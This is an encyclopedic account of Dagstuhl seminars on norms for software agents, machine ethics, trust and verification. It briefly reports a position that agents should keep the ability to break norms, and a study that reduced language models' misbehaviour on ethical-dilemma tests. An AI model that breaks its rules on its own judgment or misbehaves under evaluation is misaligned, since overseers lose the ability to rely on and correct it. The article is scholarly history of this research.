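# Schloss Dagstuhl seminars on machine ethics, AI verification and trustworthy AI

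## Schloss Dagstuhl, its seminars and what they publish

Schloss Dagstuhl, the Leibniz Center for Informatics, is a computer science research centre in Wadern, in the rural north of the German state of Saarland. Its main work is hosting meetings. In most weeks, one or two groups of researchers stay for up to a week in a manor house built in 1760 and the newer buildings around it, and each group discusses a single topic. Researchers can attend only if the centre invites them by name. The centre also runs dblp, an open bibliography of computer science with more than 8.2 million entries, and an open-access publishing house. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Jahresbericht Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports a record 80 seminars in 2025, with 2,638 participants.

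Readers interested in AI safety are most likely to see the name Dagstuhl in a reference list, as "Dagstuhl Seminar" followed by five digits. Since 2007, a series of these seminars has covered questions that AI safety shares with philosophy and older parts of computer science: how a software agent can follow norms, whether a machine can act ethically, when people should trust a robot, and how to check or explain a system that learned its behaviour from data.

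Four terms recur in that series. *Machine ethics*, sometimes called artificial morality, is the study of how to build artificial agents that follow moral, legal and social norms. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. A test covers only the cases somebody ran, while a proof covers every case within the specification but nothing its writers left out. *Explainability* is the degree to which the people concerned, such as the engineers who built a system, the doctor who uses it or the patient whose scan it has read, can understand its decisions. *Trustworthy AI*, the loosest of the four terms, describes systems that people have good grounds to rely on. It usually includes the other three, along with fairness, privacy and human oversight.

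No seminar in the 2025 or 2026 programme has "safety" in its title, as listed in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Seminar Calendar*. The subject appears under other names, such as "User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems" (January 2026) or "AI Governance: Supporting Compliance Across Phases and Roles" (July 2026), so a search for "AI safety" will miss most of the relevant seminars. A week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 dealt with the human oversight of AI systems. According to the press release on idw, a German news service for science, such oversight is needed because technical means alone cannot control the risks of wrong diagnoses or discriminatory decisions, and because the European AI Act makes it mandatory for high-risk systems. The organisers invited psychologists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, according to the German version on idw. At other seminars, safety is one aim among several.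 Lamarr Institute's *Dagstuhl Seminar Brings Together International Experts*, an account of a 2026 meeting on social intelligence in AI, describes the goal as systems that can navigate the social world "responsibly, effectively, and safely".

### The institution

The idea for the centre dates from the late 1980s. Mathematicians already had a famous research retreat at Oberwolfach, and the German Informatics Society noticed how many computer scientists were going there. It concluded that computer science needed its own centre, and Schloss Dagstuhl opened in 1990 with Reinhard Wilhelm as founding director.

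The centre is a non-profit GmbH, a German limited company, with eleven shareholders: the Informatics Society, seven German universities (Saarland, Kaiserslautern, Karlsruhe, Darmstadt, Stuttgart, Trier and Frankfurt), the Max Planck Society, and the national computer science institutes of France (INRIA) and the Netherlands (CWI). In 2005 it joined the Leibniz Association, a consortium that now has 96 research institutes, libraries and museums. The federal and state governments have jointly funded the centre since 2006. This funding has lately not kept up with staff and energy costs, so guests have paid 10 euros more a day since the start of 2026.

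The Scientific Directorate reviews every proposal, decides which seminars take place and is responsible for their scientific quality. Its members serve for three years and may serve two further terms. The Scientific Director, who is also a member, has a five-year term. Holger Hermanns of Saarland University took over that post from Raimund Seidel in May 2025. The Scientific Advisory Board and the Scientific Director together choose candidates for the directorate, and the Supervisory Board appoints them. Dagstuhl also has an Industrial Curatory Board, with members from companies such as Ericsson.

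Dagstuhl's directorate decides which questions about AI get a week-long seminar. At the end of 2025 all sixteen members worked at universities or research institutes, so no developer of frontier models had a seat. A Google researcher had left in October when his term ended. Developers' staff do take part in seminars as organisers and guests. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft Research all had staff on organising teams.

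### From proposal to seminar

Schloss Dagstuhl asks for each seminar to be proposed by three to four outstanding researchers from different institutions who together represent several research communities, according to its *Call for Proposals* in the European informatics magazine ERCIM News. Some teams in the 2026 calendar have five members. The team submits a proposal and a list of people it would like to invite. Members of the directorate review both, along with the proposers' standing, and make their decisions at a two-day meeting at the castle, held twice a year. The most recent round closed on 1 November 2026, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Call for Proposals (Deadline November 1, 2026)* (2026).

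In 2025 the directorate received 159 proposals and accepted 83, or 52 per cent. Over the past seven years the acceptance rate has ranged from 52 to 69 per cent. Schloss Dagstuhl attributes the rejections mainly to lack of space. The house has 70 guest rooms and can host at most 84 seminars a year, and the directorate now caps acceptances at about 80. A rejection may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of an idea. Acceptance means that reviewers found the topic and the guest list promising, not that the centre endorses what the guests argue.

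Accepted seminars currently wait 10 to 22 months for their slot, up from 6 to 18 months a few years ago. The decision itself takes 8 to 10 weeks, so a seminar is held one to two years after it is proposed. Seminars proposed in the April 2026 round, for example, can be expected between April 2027 and March 2028. This delay hardly matters in graph theory, but the AI systems that a proposal describes may be two generations old by the time the seminar takes place. The system therefore suits seminars on slowly changing questions, such as what it would mean for a machine to follow a norm, better than those planned around a particular model or benchmark. The directorate now schedules some repeat seminars three years after their predecessors, partly to make more room for current topics.

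Dagstuhl gives each seminar a number once it is scheduled. The first two digits are the year, the next two are the calendar week, and the last distinguishes events in the same week. The seminar on human oversight was 25272, the second event in week 27 of 2025. "AI x Philosophy: Bridging Minds and Machines", in August 2026, was 26341.

Meetings are for 30 or 45 people and last three or five days. Guests at five-day meetings arrive on Sunday and leave on Friday. The organisers propose the names, but the centre checks the list for balance before it sends invitations. If places remain after the first round, the centre asks for more names and may specify what kind of people are missing. Subsidies keep the price low for participants, and the centre's staff handle most of the administration.

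The week mixes talks with working groups, and organisers have a good deal of freedom in balancing the two. The centre has three lecture halls, plus six seminar rooms and various smaller rooms for groups that want to split off. Much of the design is meant to encourage conversation outside the sessions. Staff shuffle the seating at meals to break up cliques, and there is a whiteboard in the wine cellar. Remote participation was not a regular option in 2025, although a few experts joined single sessions by video.

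About 80 per cent of the guests in 2025 worked outside Germany, and 30 per cent were women. Of the 2,415 individual scientists who came, just under half (1,182) had never attended a seminar at Dagstuhl before. Roughly a third of those who answered the centre's questionnaire described themselves as junior researchers.

The centre balances its guest lists by research community, region, seniority and gender, but it does not list balance of opinion among its criteria. The first draft of every list comes from people who already think the topic worth a week. If thirty guests at a seminar on machine ethics agree that machines need explicit ethical rules, their agreement may be informed, since a week of argument between logicians, roboticists and philosophers is hard to get anywhere else. But it is not a survey of the field, because the organisers chose the guests.

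### Reports, manifestos and Follow-Ups

The main public record of a seminar is its Dagstuhl Report, which the centre asks every group of organisers to write. It contains a summary of the week, short abstracts of the talks and the main results, including those of the working groups, and is free to read online. Each monthly issue of the series covers one month's meetings, and 73 reports came out in 2025. The reports are meant to let people who were not there find out quickly what happened, and to give later authors something to cite. The Scientific Directorate acts as the editorial board, but the reports are not peer reviewed, so an abstract in one has about the same standing as a conference talk.

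Dagstuhl Follow-Ups was a series of peer-reviewed collections in which participants could turn what they had presented or worked out at a seminar into full papers. One volume deals with normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents whose behaviour is partly governed by explicit rules. Schloss Dagstuhl's publishing portfolio for 2025 does not include the series. Papers that grow out of a seminar now mostly appear in ordinary journals and conference proceedings, and the centre's library tries to keep track of them in a collection called "Dagstuhl's Impact". In 2025 the librarians added 153 articles, two special issues of journals and four books. That is a respectable output for a programme of this size, but it is harder to establish whether anyone built a system differently because of those articles.

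Readership figures don't help either. Document views on the centre's publication server more than doubled in 2025, to about 3.04 million, but its operators say they can hardly tell human readers from bots any more.

The third outlet, the manifesto, is the only one meant to state a common position. It comes from a separate kind of meeting, the Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop, which brings together 25 to 30 senior researchers from an established field. They present position papers on the state of the field, its weaknesses and where it should go, rather than their latest results. Afterwards they are expected to produce a manifesto that sets out open problems and research directions for the next five to ten years. The workshop's name and format are still in use in 2026, but such workshops are rare, with three in 2025 and two on the calendar for 2026.

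Two manifestos appeared in 2025. One is about what responsibility computing bears for climate change. The other, *Conversational Agents: A Framework for Evaluation* (CAFE), is a 49-page document that came out of workshop 24352, held in late August 2024. It covers how to evaluate systems that converse with their users, such as today's chatbots. This evaluation matters for safety because a developer who cannot measure how a chatbot behaves has little basis for claiming that it behaves well. Neither manifesto is about machine ethics or the verification of neural networks.

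Most of the record of the meetings covered here consists of reports rather than manifestos, and a report does not commit the participants to anything. It lists who spoke and on what, and summarises what the working groups came up with. When a later paper cites "Dagstuhl" for a conclusion about moral machines, the words may come from the organisers' summary, a working group of six or a single speaker, and it is worth checking which. Even the roboticists who did agree on a joint roadmap published it in a magazine and not as a manifesto. The earliest meeting, the first seminar on norms for software agents, needs separate treatment because it took place four years before both series, Reports and Manifestos, began in 2011.

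One of the two Perspectives Workshops of 2026 addresses current worries about AI more directly than most of the earlier programme. In April, Alvaro Cárdenas Mora of the University of California, Santa Cruz, Kathrin Grosse of IBM Research, Nicole Nichols of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin convened a week on autonomous AI agents in computer security (26162). Under the format's rules, the workshop should produce a manifesto, which would give the field a position on AI agents that a group of named researchers has agreed to defend.

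## Norms for software agents and the 2016 seminar on moral machines, 2007 to 2018

Dagstuhl's seminars on norms began some years before its 2016 seminar on moral machines, and they started with software agents that trade and negotiate. These agents often have different owners and goals. Nobody controls all of them, so somebody has to set rules, which the agents might break. Researchers in normative multi-agent systems (NorMAS) met at Dagstuhl five times to work on this problem.

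| Seminar | Dates | Organisers | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07122 | 18–23 March 2007 | Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre, Harko Verhagen | What norms are and how to represent them |
| 09121 | 15–20 March 2009 | Boella, Pablo Noriega, Gabriella Pigozzi, Verhagen | Compliance, detection and enforcement |
| 12111 | 11–16 March 2012 | Giulia Andrighetto, Guido Governatori, Noriega, van der Torre | Taking stock of the field in a book |
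| 15131 | 22–27 March 2015 | Amit Chopra, van der Torre, Verhagen, Serena Villata | Social computing, governance, agreement technologies |
| 18171 | 22–27 April 2018 | Mehdi Dastani, Jürgen Dix, Verhagen, Villata | Responsibility |

Verhagen, of Stockholm University, helped to organise four of the five seminars, and van der Torre, of the University of Luxembourg, helped to organise three. The seminars were more like regular meetings of one community than separate samples of opinion.

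### Preventing violations or punishing them

Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007), the announcement of the first seminar, describes norms as soft constraints because not all agents follow them. A designer who wants compliance can use *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, or *enforcement*, in which violations remain possible but somebody watches for them and responds with sanctions. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat this choice as a design problem that game theory can help analyse.

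An auction site might have a norm that the winning bidder pays within three days. The site could regiment this norm by accepting a bid only if the money is already in the site's own account, and taking the money when the auction closes. It could instead enforce the norm by letting agents bid freely, checking on the fourth day who has paid, and fining or barring those who have not.

Regimentation is safer for some norms, but it can also prevent an agent from doing what it should. If the seller ships a box of bricks, the buyer ought to withhold payment, and on the regimented site it can't. Following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) argue in *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems* that norms are general directives, which cannot cover every case or avoid every conflict with other norms. They want agents to remain able to break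 a norm when complying would harm the system as a whole. They also regard a rising number of violations as a typical sign that a norm needs changing, not that punishments should be harsher. They allow an agent to give up some of this freedom voluntarily. In a virtual community that bans nudity, for example, a player could let the software disable the offending actions.

Sanctions deter only agents that have something to lose. Boella and colleagues quote an account of "griefers" in an online world who used disposable characters to cheat other players and soon abandoned them. Barring such a character achieves little, because the player would soon abandon it anyway.

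The possibility of violation is also why the field needed a special logic. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, covers *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which apply only when someone has broken another obligation. For example, a buyer ought to pay, and a buyer who has not paid ought to return the goods. On the regimented site, the second norm would never apply because buyers could not break the first.

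### How the themes shifted

The 2007 seminar started from a definition of a normative multi-agent system in which agents decide whether to follow explicit norms, and the normative system specifies how far agents may change those norms. After four days the participants agreed on a new definition, based on the system's mechanisms for creating, communicating, modifying and enforcing norms and for detecting violations. Boella and colleagues see this as a move from a legalistic view, where an authority regulates from above, to an "interactionist" view, where norms emerge among the agents themselves. When the participants voted on future scenarios, over half preferred social ones such as the virtual world Second Life, and under a fifth preferred electronic commerce.

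Their favourite illustration is a monster in Sony's online game EverQuest that the designers meant to be unkillable. Close to 200 players from rival guilds formed a coalition that no designer had planned and nearly killed the monster. Sony stepped in to save it, then let the players win the next day.

Boella, Verhagen and van der Torre (2007), in *07122 Abstracts Collection*, list technical talks, including one on how an automated forestry machine should choose which trees to leave standing and another on control mechanisms in Dutch health insurance. Thomas Ågotnes presented a logic for reasoning about what is obligatory under a given set of norms. He and his co-authors showed that checking a system against such norms can be easy or take exponential time, depending on how the model is written down and whether the norms are known in advance.

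By 2009 the enthusiasm for Second Life had faded. The 44 participants were more interested in compliance, detection and enforcement, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), and deontic logic had lost ground to newer methods such as argumentation theory. The organisers concluded that the field probably had no right methodology.

The 2012 meeting was a writing project. In its report in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2012), Natasha Alechina of the University of Nottingham warns that an agent would need exponential computation to find the best way to minimise its sanctions, so practical agents must reason about norms more crudely.

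In 2015 the organisers turned to governance, citing the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2015). Joris Hulstijn of TU Delft described badly designed governance structures that had caused failures, and concluded that designers can secure basic accountability by building an "opposition" into a structure.

The last meeting of the series, in 2018, was about how to define, model and compute responsibility when autonomous systems act together. One of its four working groups discussed machine learning. Because learned systems are usually opaque, the group suggested preparing the training data so that the system follows norms, and adding explicit symbolic reasoning to the learned part, as Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) reports. The outline is sensible, but it came eleven years into the series.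 A 2023 seminar returned to normative reasoning under a different title.

### The 2013 volume and the handbook

*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), the book from the 2012 meeting, is the fourth volume of Dagstuhl Follow-Ups. It has 241 pages and seven chapters, which the seminar's discussion groups drafted. The first chapter compares three definitions of a normative multi-agent system, and the second introduces deontic logic and normative reasoning. The third, one of the shortest at 22 pages, surveys the languages and architectures for programming and verifying such systems. The fourth is about building systems around regulatory mechanisms and ends with its five authors' individual views. The fifth covers how social norms arise, spread, stabilise and change, and the sixth covers computer simulation of the same process. The seventh, which has 22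 authors, collects applications, including data licensing, wireless grids and autonomous vehicles.

One of the seven working groups in 2012 studied how an agent takes norms into account in its own reasoning and what architecture it needs to do so. The published book has no chapter devoted to this question, the one closest to machine ethics.

In 2015 the organisers planned a fuller handbook and hoped to send the text to their publisher, College Publications, within a year (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2015). The work took longer, and the handbook was still forthcoming when Pigozzi and van der Torre introduced journal versions of four contributions in *Editorial*. Villata edited another special issue in April 2018, with papers on verification, norm dynamics and institutions (*Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2018). The handbook came out in 2018, according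 to a listing by the bookseller AbeBooks (*Handbook of Normative Multiagent Systems*, 2018).

### Engineering Moral Agents

Seminar 16222, "Engineering Moral Agents – from Human Morality to Artificial Morality", took place from 29 May to 3 June 2016, between the last two NorMAS meetings. Its subject was how a single machine could tell right from wrong for itself. The organisers were Michael Fisher, a verification researcher at the University of Liverpool; Christian List, a philosopher at the London School of Economics; Marija Slavkovik, a computer scientist at the University of Bergen; and Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England. The 26 participants came from robotics, philosophy, law, security and political science, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016). One of them was Holger Hermanns, now the centre's Scientific Director.

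Tutorials took up the first part of the week, since few of the engineers had formal training in ethics and few of the philosophers knew the state of AI. The participants then split into two groups, one on formalising moral reasoning and one on implementing it. *Engineering Moral Machines*, which the organisers (Fisher, List and colleagues) wrote for a German computing journal, gives the fullest account of the arguments. Nine participants wrote a position paper, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which goes further into the engineering.

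Both texts compare two ways to build a moral machine. In the *constraint-based approach*, people write down rules and the software checks each possible action against them before the machine acts. Charisi and colleagues describe one such system, built by Louise Dennis, Fisher and others. Its designers rank abstract principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each available action with the principles it would violate, and the agent picks the least unethical action. Because the ranking and the choice are explicit, engineers can prove mathematically that the agent always chooses as intended. The proof does not cover the labels, so if a sensor misses a pedestrian, the agent may reason correctly and still pick a fatal manoeuvre.

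The main drawback of this approach is that people have to supply the rules. Moral rules are often vague, depend on context and conflict with one another, and Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which start with a ban on harming humans, don't specify what a machine should do when it must choose between a grave harm to one person and a lesser harm to several. Programmers also have to spell out every piece of common sense the rules rely on, and reasoning takes more computation when they use a more expressive language.

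In the *training approach*, the machine learns from moral problems paired with the right answers, so nobody needs a finished theory. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who both attended, had built a small system of this kind. Each case compares two actions, using whole numbers to rate how much harm, benefit or respect for autonomy each involves. From these cases, the program works out a general rule for preferring one action to another.

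According to Fisher and colleagues, training is slow, expensive and prone to error, and developers may have to repeat it for every new system. They also say that somebody must decide the right answers, on which even moral philosophers disagree, and that the trained machine may be unable to explain its choices. This last problem depends on the method, since the Andersons' program produces a rule that people can read. Charisi and colleagues add that developers still choose a moral theory when they train a machine. A developer who records the consequences of actions but not the motives behind them has already made much of that choice.

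### Three ways to formalise ethics

The first group discussed what a machine-readable moral theory would look like. Some answers use logic. John Horty of the University of Maryland represents moral rules in default logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger reason overrides it. Marek Sergot of Imperial College London spoke about conditional commands with priorities and exceptions. Such logics suit verification. They can also express theories that forbid some acts whatever the results, and Fisher and colleagues think these theories are closer to ordinary morality.

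Marcus Pivato of the University of Cergy-Pontoise presented the approach from economics. Each affected person *i* gets a utility function *uᵢ*, and the machine picks the action *a* for which the sum of the expected utilities E[*uᵢ*(*a*)] is largest. This fits utilitarianism well. Philosophers have tried to express other theories in the same form by redefining what counts as a consequence. For example, a ban on lying becomes a preference for outcomes in which one has told no lies. The group concluded that any theory can be made to fit if "consequence" includes enough context, but the result no longer helps a programmer.

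List presented a third approach, which he had developed with Franz Dietrich. It has three parts:

- The *rightness function* R takes the set X of options open to the agent and returns R(X), the options in X that are morally permissible.
- The *relevant properties* are the features of the options that matter morally in a given context. Some are about consequences. Others are *relational*, which means that they concern how an option relates to the context of choice, such as whether it satisfies a norm that applies there.
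- The *betterness relation* ranks sets of properties. An option is permissible if its relevant properties are at least as good as those of every other option in X.

Dietrich and List proved that the second and third parts are enough to represent any rightness function within a large class.

Fisher and colleagues quote, but do not work through, a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that shows how this works. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. The options are therefore X = {rescue, wait}.

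For a utilitarian, the relevant properties are Jones's remaining pain and the viewers' lost enjoyment, and the option with the smaller total is better. Suppose an hour of shocks counts as 1,000,000 units and each viewer's lost quarter of an hour as 1. With *n* viewers, the total is *n* units for rescuing and 1,000,000 for waiting. R(X) is {rescue} for fewer than a million viewers and {wait} for more. At exactly a million, both options are permissible.

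Another theory does not add up small losses. Its only relevant property is "leaves someone in severe pain to spare others a minor loss", and an option without this property is better than one with it. Waiting has the property and rescuing does not, so R(X) = {rescue} however many people are watching. The property is relational because it depends on the alternatives. If nobody could reach Jones, X would contain only "wait", and waiting would not have the property. Dietrich and List would class this theory as non-consequentialist and the utilitarian one as consequentialist. Both are universalistic, since each counts the same properties in every context.

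With 10,000 viewers, the two theories agree on the rescue but differ on the reason. The group left open whether a machine needs to get only the "how" of moral action right or the "why" as well. The Jones case is a reason to care about the "why", because two machines that each followed one of the theories would act the same in tests on local matches but differently during a World Cup final, when far more people are watching.

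The formalism does not settle which theory is correct or how a camera can recognise severe pain. Joseph Halpern of Cornell University pointed out that real machines have limited time and information, and that ethics has no developed counterpart to the economists' idea of bounded rationality. Under such limits, simple rules might do better than a search for the best outcome.

### The ethical black box and the incomplete moral code

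The second group agreed that some machines, including driverless cars, should carry an *ethical black box*, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would record the machine's internal moral decision-making so that investigators could examine it after an accident. Charisi and colleagues wanted an industry standard for the device and a single mandatory version for driverless cars. They left open what data it should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy. Winfield and Jirotka developed the specification further in a separate 2017 paper.

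The idea suits a machine with explicit rules, where the log would record which principle outranked which. It is harder to apply to a neural network, whose internal states are long lists of numbers. Charisi and colleagues themselves warn that if a system is sufficiently complex, any explanation people can follow will be simplified and partly inaccurate.

In the closing discussion Kai Spiekermann, a political philosopher at the London School of Economics, questioned the assumption, common in machine ethics and behind much of the week's discussion, that engineers must first formalise common-sense morality completely. He argued that nobody asks this of human beings. People agree on clear cases, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, and argue passionately about the rest, yet they count as moral agents because they can reason about their choices and justify them. Engineers might therefore aim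 for those abilities instead of a complete moral code.

Charisi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, writing that an algorithm must specify every scenario in which an ethical decision can arise. Spiekermann's view has held up better on this point, since today's language models respond to moral problems that no programmer listed. But Spiekermann's view makes verification difficult, because "can justify its choices" is not a precise specification.

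Charisi and colleagues do not expect formal proof to cover a whole machine. They think engineers can prove properties of the core parts that follow rules and must test the rest, and they doubt that opaque learned components are suitable for critical systems. They also sketch two hybrids. In one, a machine follows a fixed policy wherever a human life is at stake and learns its owner's preferences on lesser matters. In the other, it learns to recognise what is ethically at stake and then applies a programmed theory. They knew of no working system of either kind. The paper ends with misuse, including that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in March 2016, sixteen hours after its release, because users had taught it to make offensive statements.

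### Rules and training since 2016

Tay was a learning system, and few people at the seminar specialised in those. The organisers admitted in their summary that the machine learning community was "severely under-represented" and called for more effort to include it. This weakens the seminar's comparison of rules with large-scale training, because specialists in verification and logic could argue for rules but hardly anyone was there to argue for training. The organisers hoped to hold a second seminar in 2018, and the successor, Seminar 19171, took place in April 2019.

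Developers have since built the leading AI models by training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested several kinds of moral training on older versions of Claude. When they trained a model directly on cases resembling a test of fictional dilemmas, its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not. This method is close to what the 2016 participants meant by training, which was to use a collection of dilemmas with the right answers attached. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

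Written principles are in use again, but models now learn from them instead of having each action checked against them. The experiments also suggest an answer to the question the first group left open, since the training that generalized best covered reasons as well as verdicts. This approach still lacks the advantage that Fisher and colleagues claimed for explicit rules, because nobody can yet prove that a model trained on a constitution will follow it.

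## Trust in machines and responsible robotics, 2019 to 2026

The follow-up that the 2016 organisers had hoped for took place from 22 to 26 April 2019, a day shorter than usual because of Easter. Seminar 19171, "Ethics and Trust: Principles, Verification and Validation", had 35 participants. Fisher, List and Slavkovik were organisers again, joined by Astrid Weiss, a human-robot interaction researcher at TU Wien.

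The 2016 participants had mostly discussed what goes on inside a moral machine, and said less about the people who have to live with one. A patient might be too afraid to use a care robot that follows its ethical rules perfectly, yet quickly come to trust a charming one that has no rules. Fisher, List and colleagues write in *Ethics and Trust* that society will accept autonomous machines only if people believe that the machines are reliable and are trying to help. They also wanted progress on two problems left over from 2016, how to build ethical machines in practice and how to check them, so they invited roboticists and specialists in human-robot interaction as well as philosophers and computer scientists.

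The organisers went further and claimed that worries about ethics and trust were holding back autonomous systems more than any engineering problem was. The week's results do not establish this, and a roboticist at a later seminar gave reasons to doubt it.

### Three accounts of trust

Three speakers each divided trust into kinds in a different way. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, argued that people have several kinds of trust at once. *Capacity trust* is the belief that an agent is capable and reliable, and *moral trust* is the belief that it is sincere and ethical. He presented evidence that ordinary people make these distinctions, along with a questionnaire that measures each of the four components.

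Spiekermann started from the way people talk about trust. "I trust my car to get us to Trier" is about reliability, while trusting a friend is about commitment. People are disappointed when a car breaks down but feel betrayed when a friend lets them down. Spiekermann thought that reliability trust applied most readily to machines, especially when engineers can specify the expected behaviour precisely. The hard cases were those that involved commitment or where nobody had specified the expected behaviour.

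Andreas Matthias, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, distinguished trust in a process from trust in shared values. Certification can secure only trust in a process. Trust in shared values requires a robot's values to match those of its particular user, so that it treats the user as an end in Immanuel Kant's sense, not merely as a means to somebody else's goals.

Suppose a robot orders an elderly man's tablets. If it fails to order a refill, Malle would expect the man's capacity trust to fall, and Spiekermann would expect him to be disappointed. If the robot has been steering him towards its manufacturer's brand, he loses moral trust and may well feel betrayed. An inspector could certify that the robot orders what the doctor prescribed but, in Matthias's view, could not certify that it shares the man's opinion on whether a longer life is worth the side effects.

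Malle and Matthias seem to disagree about testing. Malle discussed how one might run verification tests for moral trust, while Matthias held that certification can cover only the process. Matthias's position is stronger for values on which users differ, because a certificate covers a whole product line and the alignment he describes is with one person. An inspector could certify the procedure by which a robot learns its owner's values, but the owner would still be trusting a process. Malle's tests still make sense for standards that nearly everyone shares, such as that a robot should not lie about what it has ordered.

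Matthias also doubted that the technology sector, as currently organised, could deliver trust in shared values. This doubt is understandable if a manufacturer earns money from the data its robots collect or the products they recommend.

All three accounts are about the person who trusts. Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol added that trust is subjective and comes and goes, but that engineers should be able to demonstrate that a system is trustworthy. A manufacturer could raise a robot's score on a trust questionnaire by giving it a friendlier face, without making it any safer.

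### What Dennis could prove

Louise Dennis, then at the University of Liverpool, described what engineers can demonstrate about systems with explicitly programmed ethics. Her group used *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Fisher and colleagues report that she tentatively sorted the provable properties into three kinds:

- *Correct implementation.* The system always makes the most ethical choice according to the theory its programmers gave it.
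- *Sanity checks.* The encoded ethics has the consequences that people would expect, for instance that the system always evacuates a house when there is a fire.
- *Specific scenarios.* The system behaves acceptably in a particular situation, possibly with probabilities attached to the outcomes.

The fire example shows why the first kind of check is not enough. Suppose a programmer gives a home-management system two principles, "do not disturb the residents at night" and "keep the residents out of danger", and accidentally ranks the first above the second. The system then lets everyone sleep through a fire. It still passes the first check because it applied the ranking correctly, but it fails the sanity check because the model checker finds a reachable state with a fire at night and no evacuation.

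After the programmer has corrected the ranking, a scenario check might cover a kitchen fire at three in the morning. If the smoke detector works 98 per cent of the time and the residents respond to 95 per cent of alarms, the probability that they get out is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent. People, rather than the model checker, have to decide whether that is good enough.

Sanity checks catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for, but using them was still well ahead of common practice in machine ethics. Suzanne Tolmeijer of the University of Zurich, who was surveying the field, found that half of the papers she had selected did not properly evaluate the machine they described.

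Dennis's method needs written-down ethics, so it does not apply directly to a neural network. Andrea Aler Tubella of Umeå University presented an alternative for opaque systems, the "Glass Box". Engineers translate a moral value into checkable norms for a particular context, then monitor the system's inputs and outputs against them. They don't need to understand how the system works internally, but the guarantee depends on how well the norms capture the value.

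### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

An eleven-member working group discussed whether AI systems can be genuine moral decision makers. Some participants thought they clearly can, and others thought they clearly cannot. Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, had argued in his tutorial that they cannot, because ethical discernment is more than computation.

The group tried to find out where the disagreement came from. Its members began with a minimal condition for agency of any kind, which is that it makes sense to explain a thing's behaviour by its intentions. A dog that follows a man around because he has a sausage in his pocket meets this condition, and a falling raindrop does not. They then ranked agents from "thin" to "thick" on three dimensions:

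| Agent | Reasoning capacity | Autonomy | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | High | High | High |
| Chimpanzees | Low | High | High |
| Self-driving car | Intermediate? | Quite high | None |
| Thermostat | None or low | None or low | None |

Someone who thinks a moral agent must score high on all three will rule out the car however well it drives, while someone who cares only about reasoning and autonomy can imagine a better car that qualifies. Much of the dispute is therefore about what moral agency requires rather than what machines can do. Progress in AI won't settle it, although today's language models would belong much higher in the first column than the car of 2019.

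The group also discussed a moral version of John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a manual, which is supposed to show that manipulating symbols is not understanding. In the moral version, the messages are about right and wrong. Many members found this version less convincing, because a system might be able to act as a moral agent without understanding in Searle's sense. Several agreed that consciousness is necessary for being owed moral consideration but not for being a moral agent.

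Autonomy proved hard to define. Under some definitions, an autonomous system revises its own goals, while under others it pursues fixed goals without intervention or behaves in ways that people can predict only by running it. The choice of definition affects verification, which is feasible for a robot with fixed goals and much harder for one that revises them.

### Conflicting norms in 2019 and 2023

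Another group, led by Dennis, asked how to build a practical system. Fisher and colleagues describe a six-stage path that starts with philosophy, law and related disciplines. Designers then decide what the system must represent, such as stakeholders, values and plans, and choose a theory, such as deontic logic, to connect them. The remaining stages are design, implementation and analysis, which includes proof, simulation and testing. The group expected designers to move back and forth between stages. It found the largest gaps in the practical stages, where engineers lacked tools for understanding and checking neural networks.

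The group's first case study was a machine that follows many norms from different sources. A hospital robot might have a legal duty of confidentiality, a professional duty to report falls and a social duty to be polite to visitors. Sometimes one norm requires an action that another forbids. Conflicts can also arise because many robots have a low-level obstacle-avoidance routine that overrides explicit reasoning, so a robot could break a norm before its ethical software has evaluated the action. Norms also depend on context, which a robot often identifies with a neural network that can be wrong.

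Designers can detect some conflicts in advance, but only in contexts they have modelled. For other conflicts, the group suggested using an "ethical fail safe" if one exists. Otherwise the machine might pick an action at random, consult a learned "shadow" of its norms, or weigh the sanctions for each violation. None of these is very satisfying. A random choice may be defensible between two equally bad options, but most hospitals would probably not buy a robot that made decisions this way.

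The second case study was algorithmic bias, and the group admitted that it had little expertise in the subject and did not know the literature. The 2016 organisers had already complained about the shortage of machine learning researchers, so the gap had lasted three years. The group did make one useful point from its own side of the field, that explicit rules can be biased too. For example, "women and children first" is a transparent norm for evacuating a ship, but it discriminates against men.

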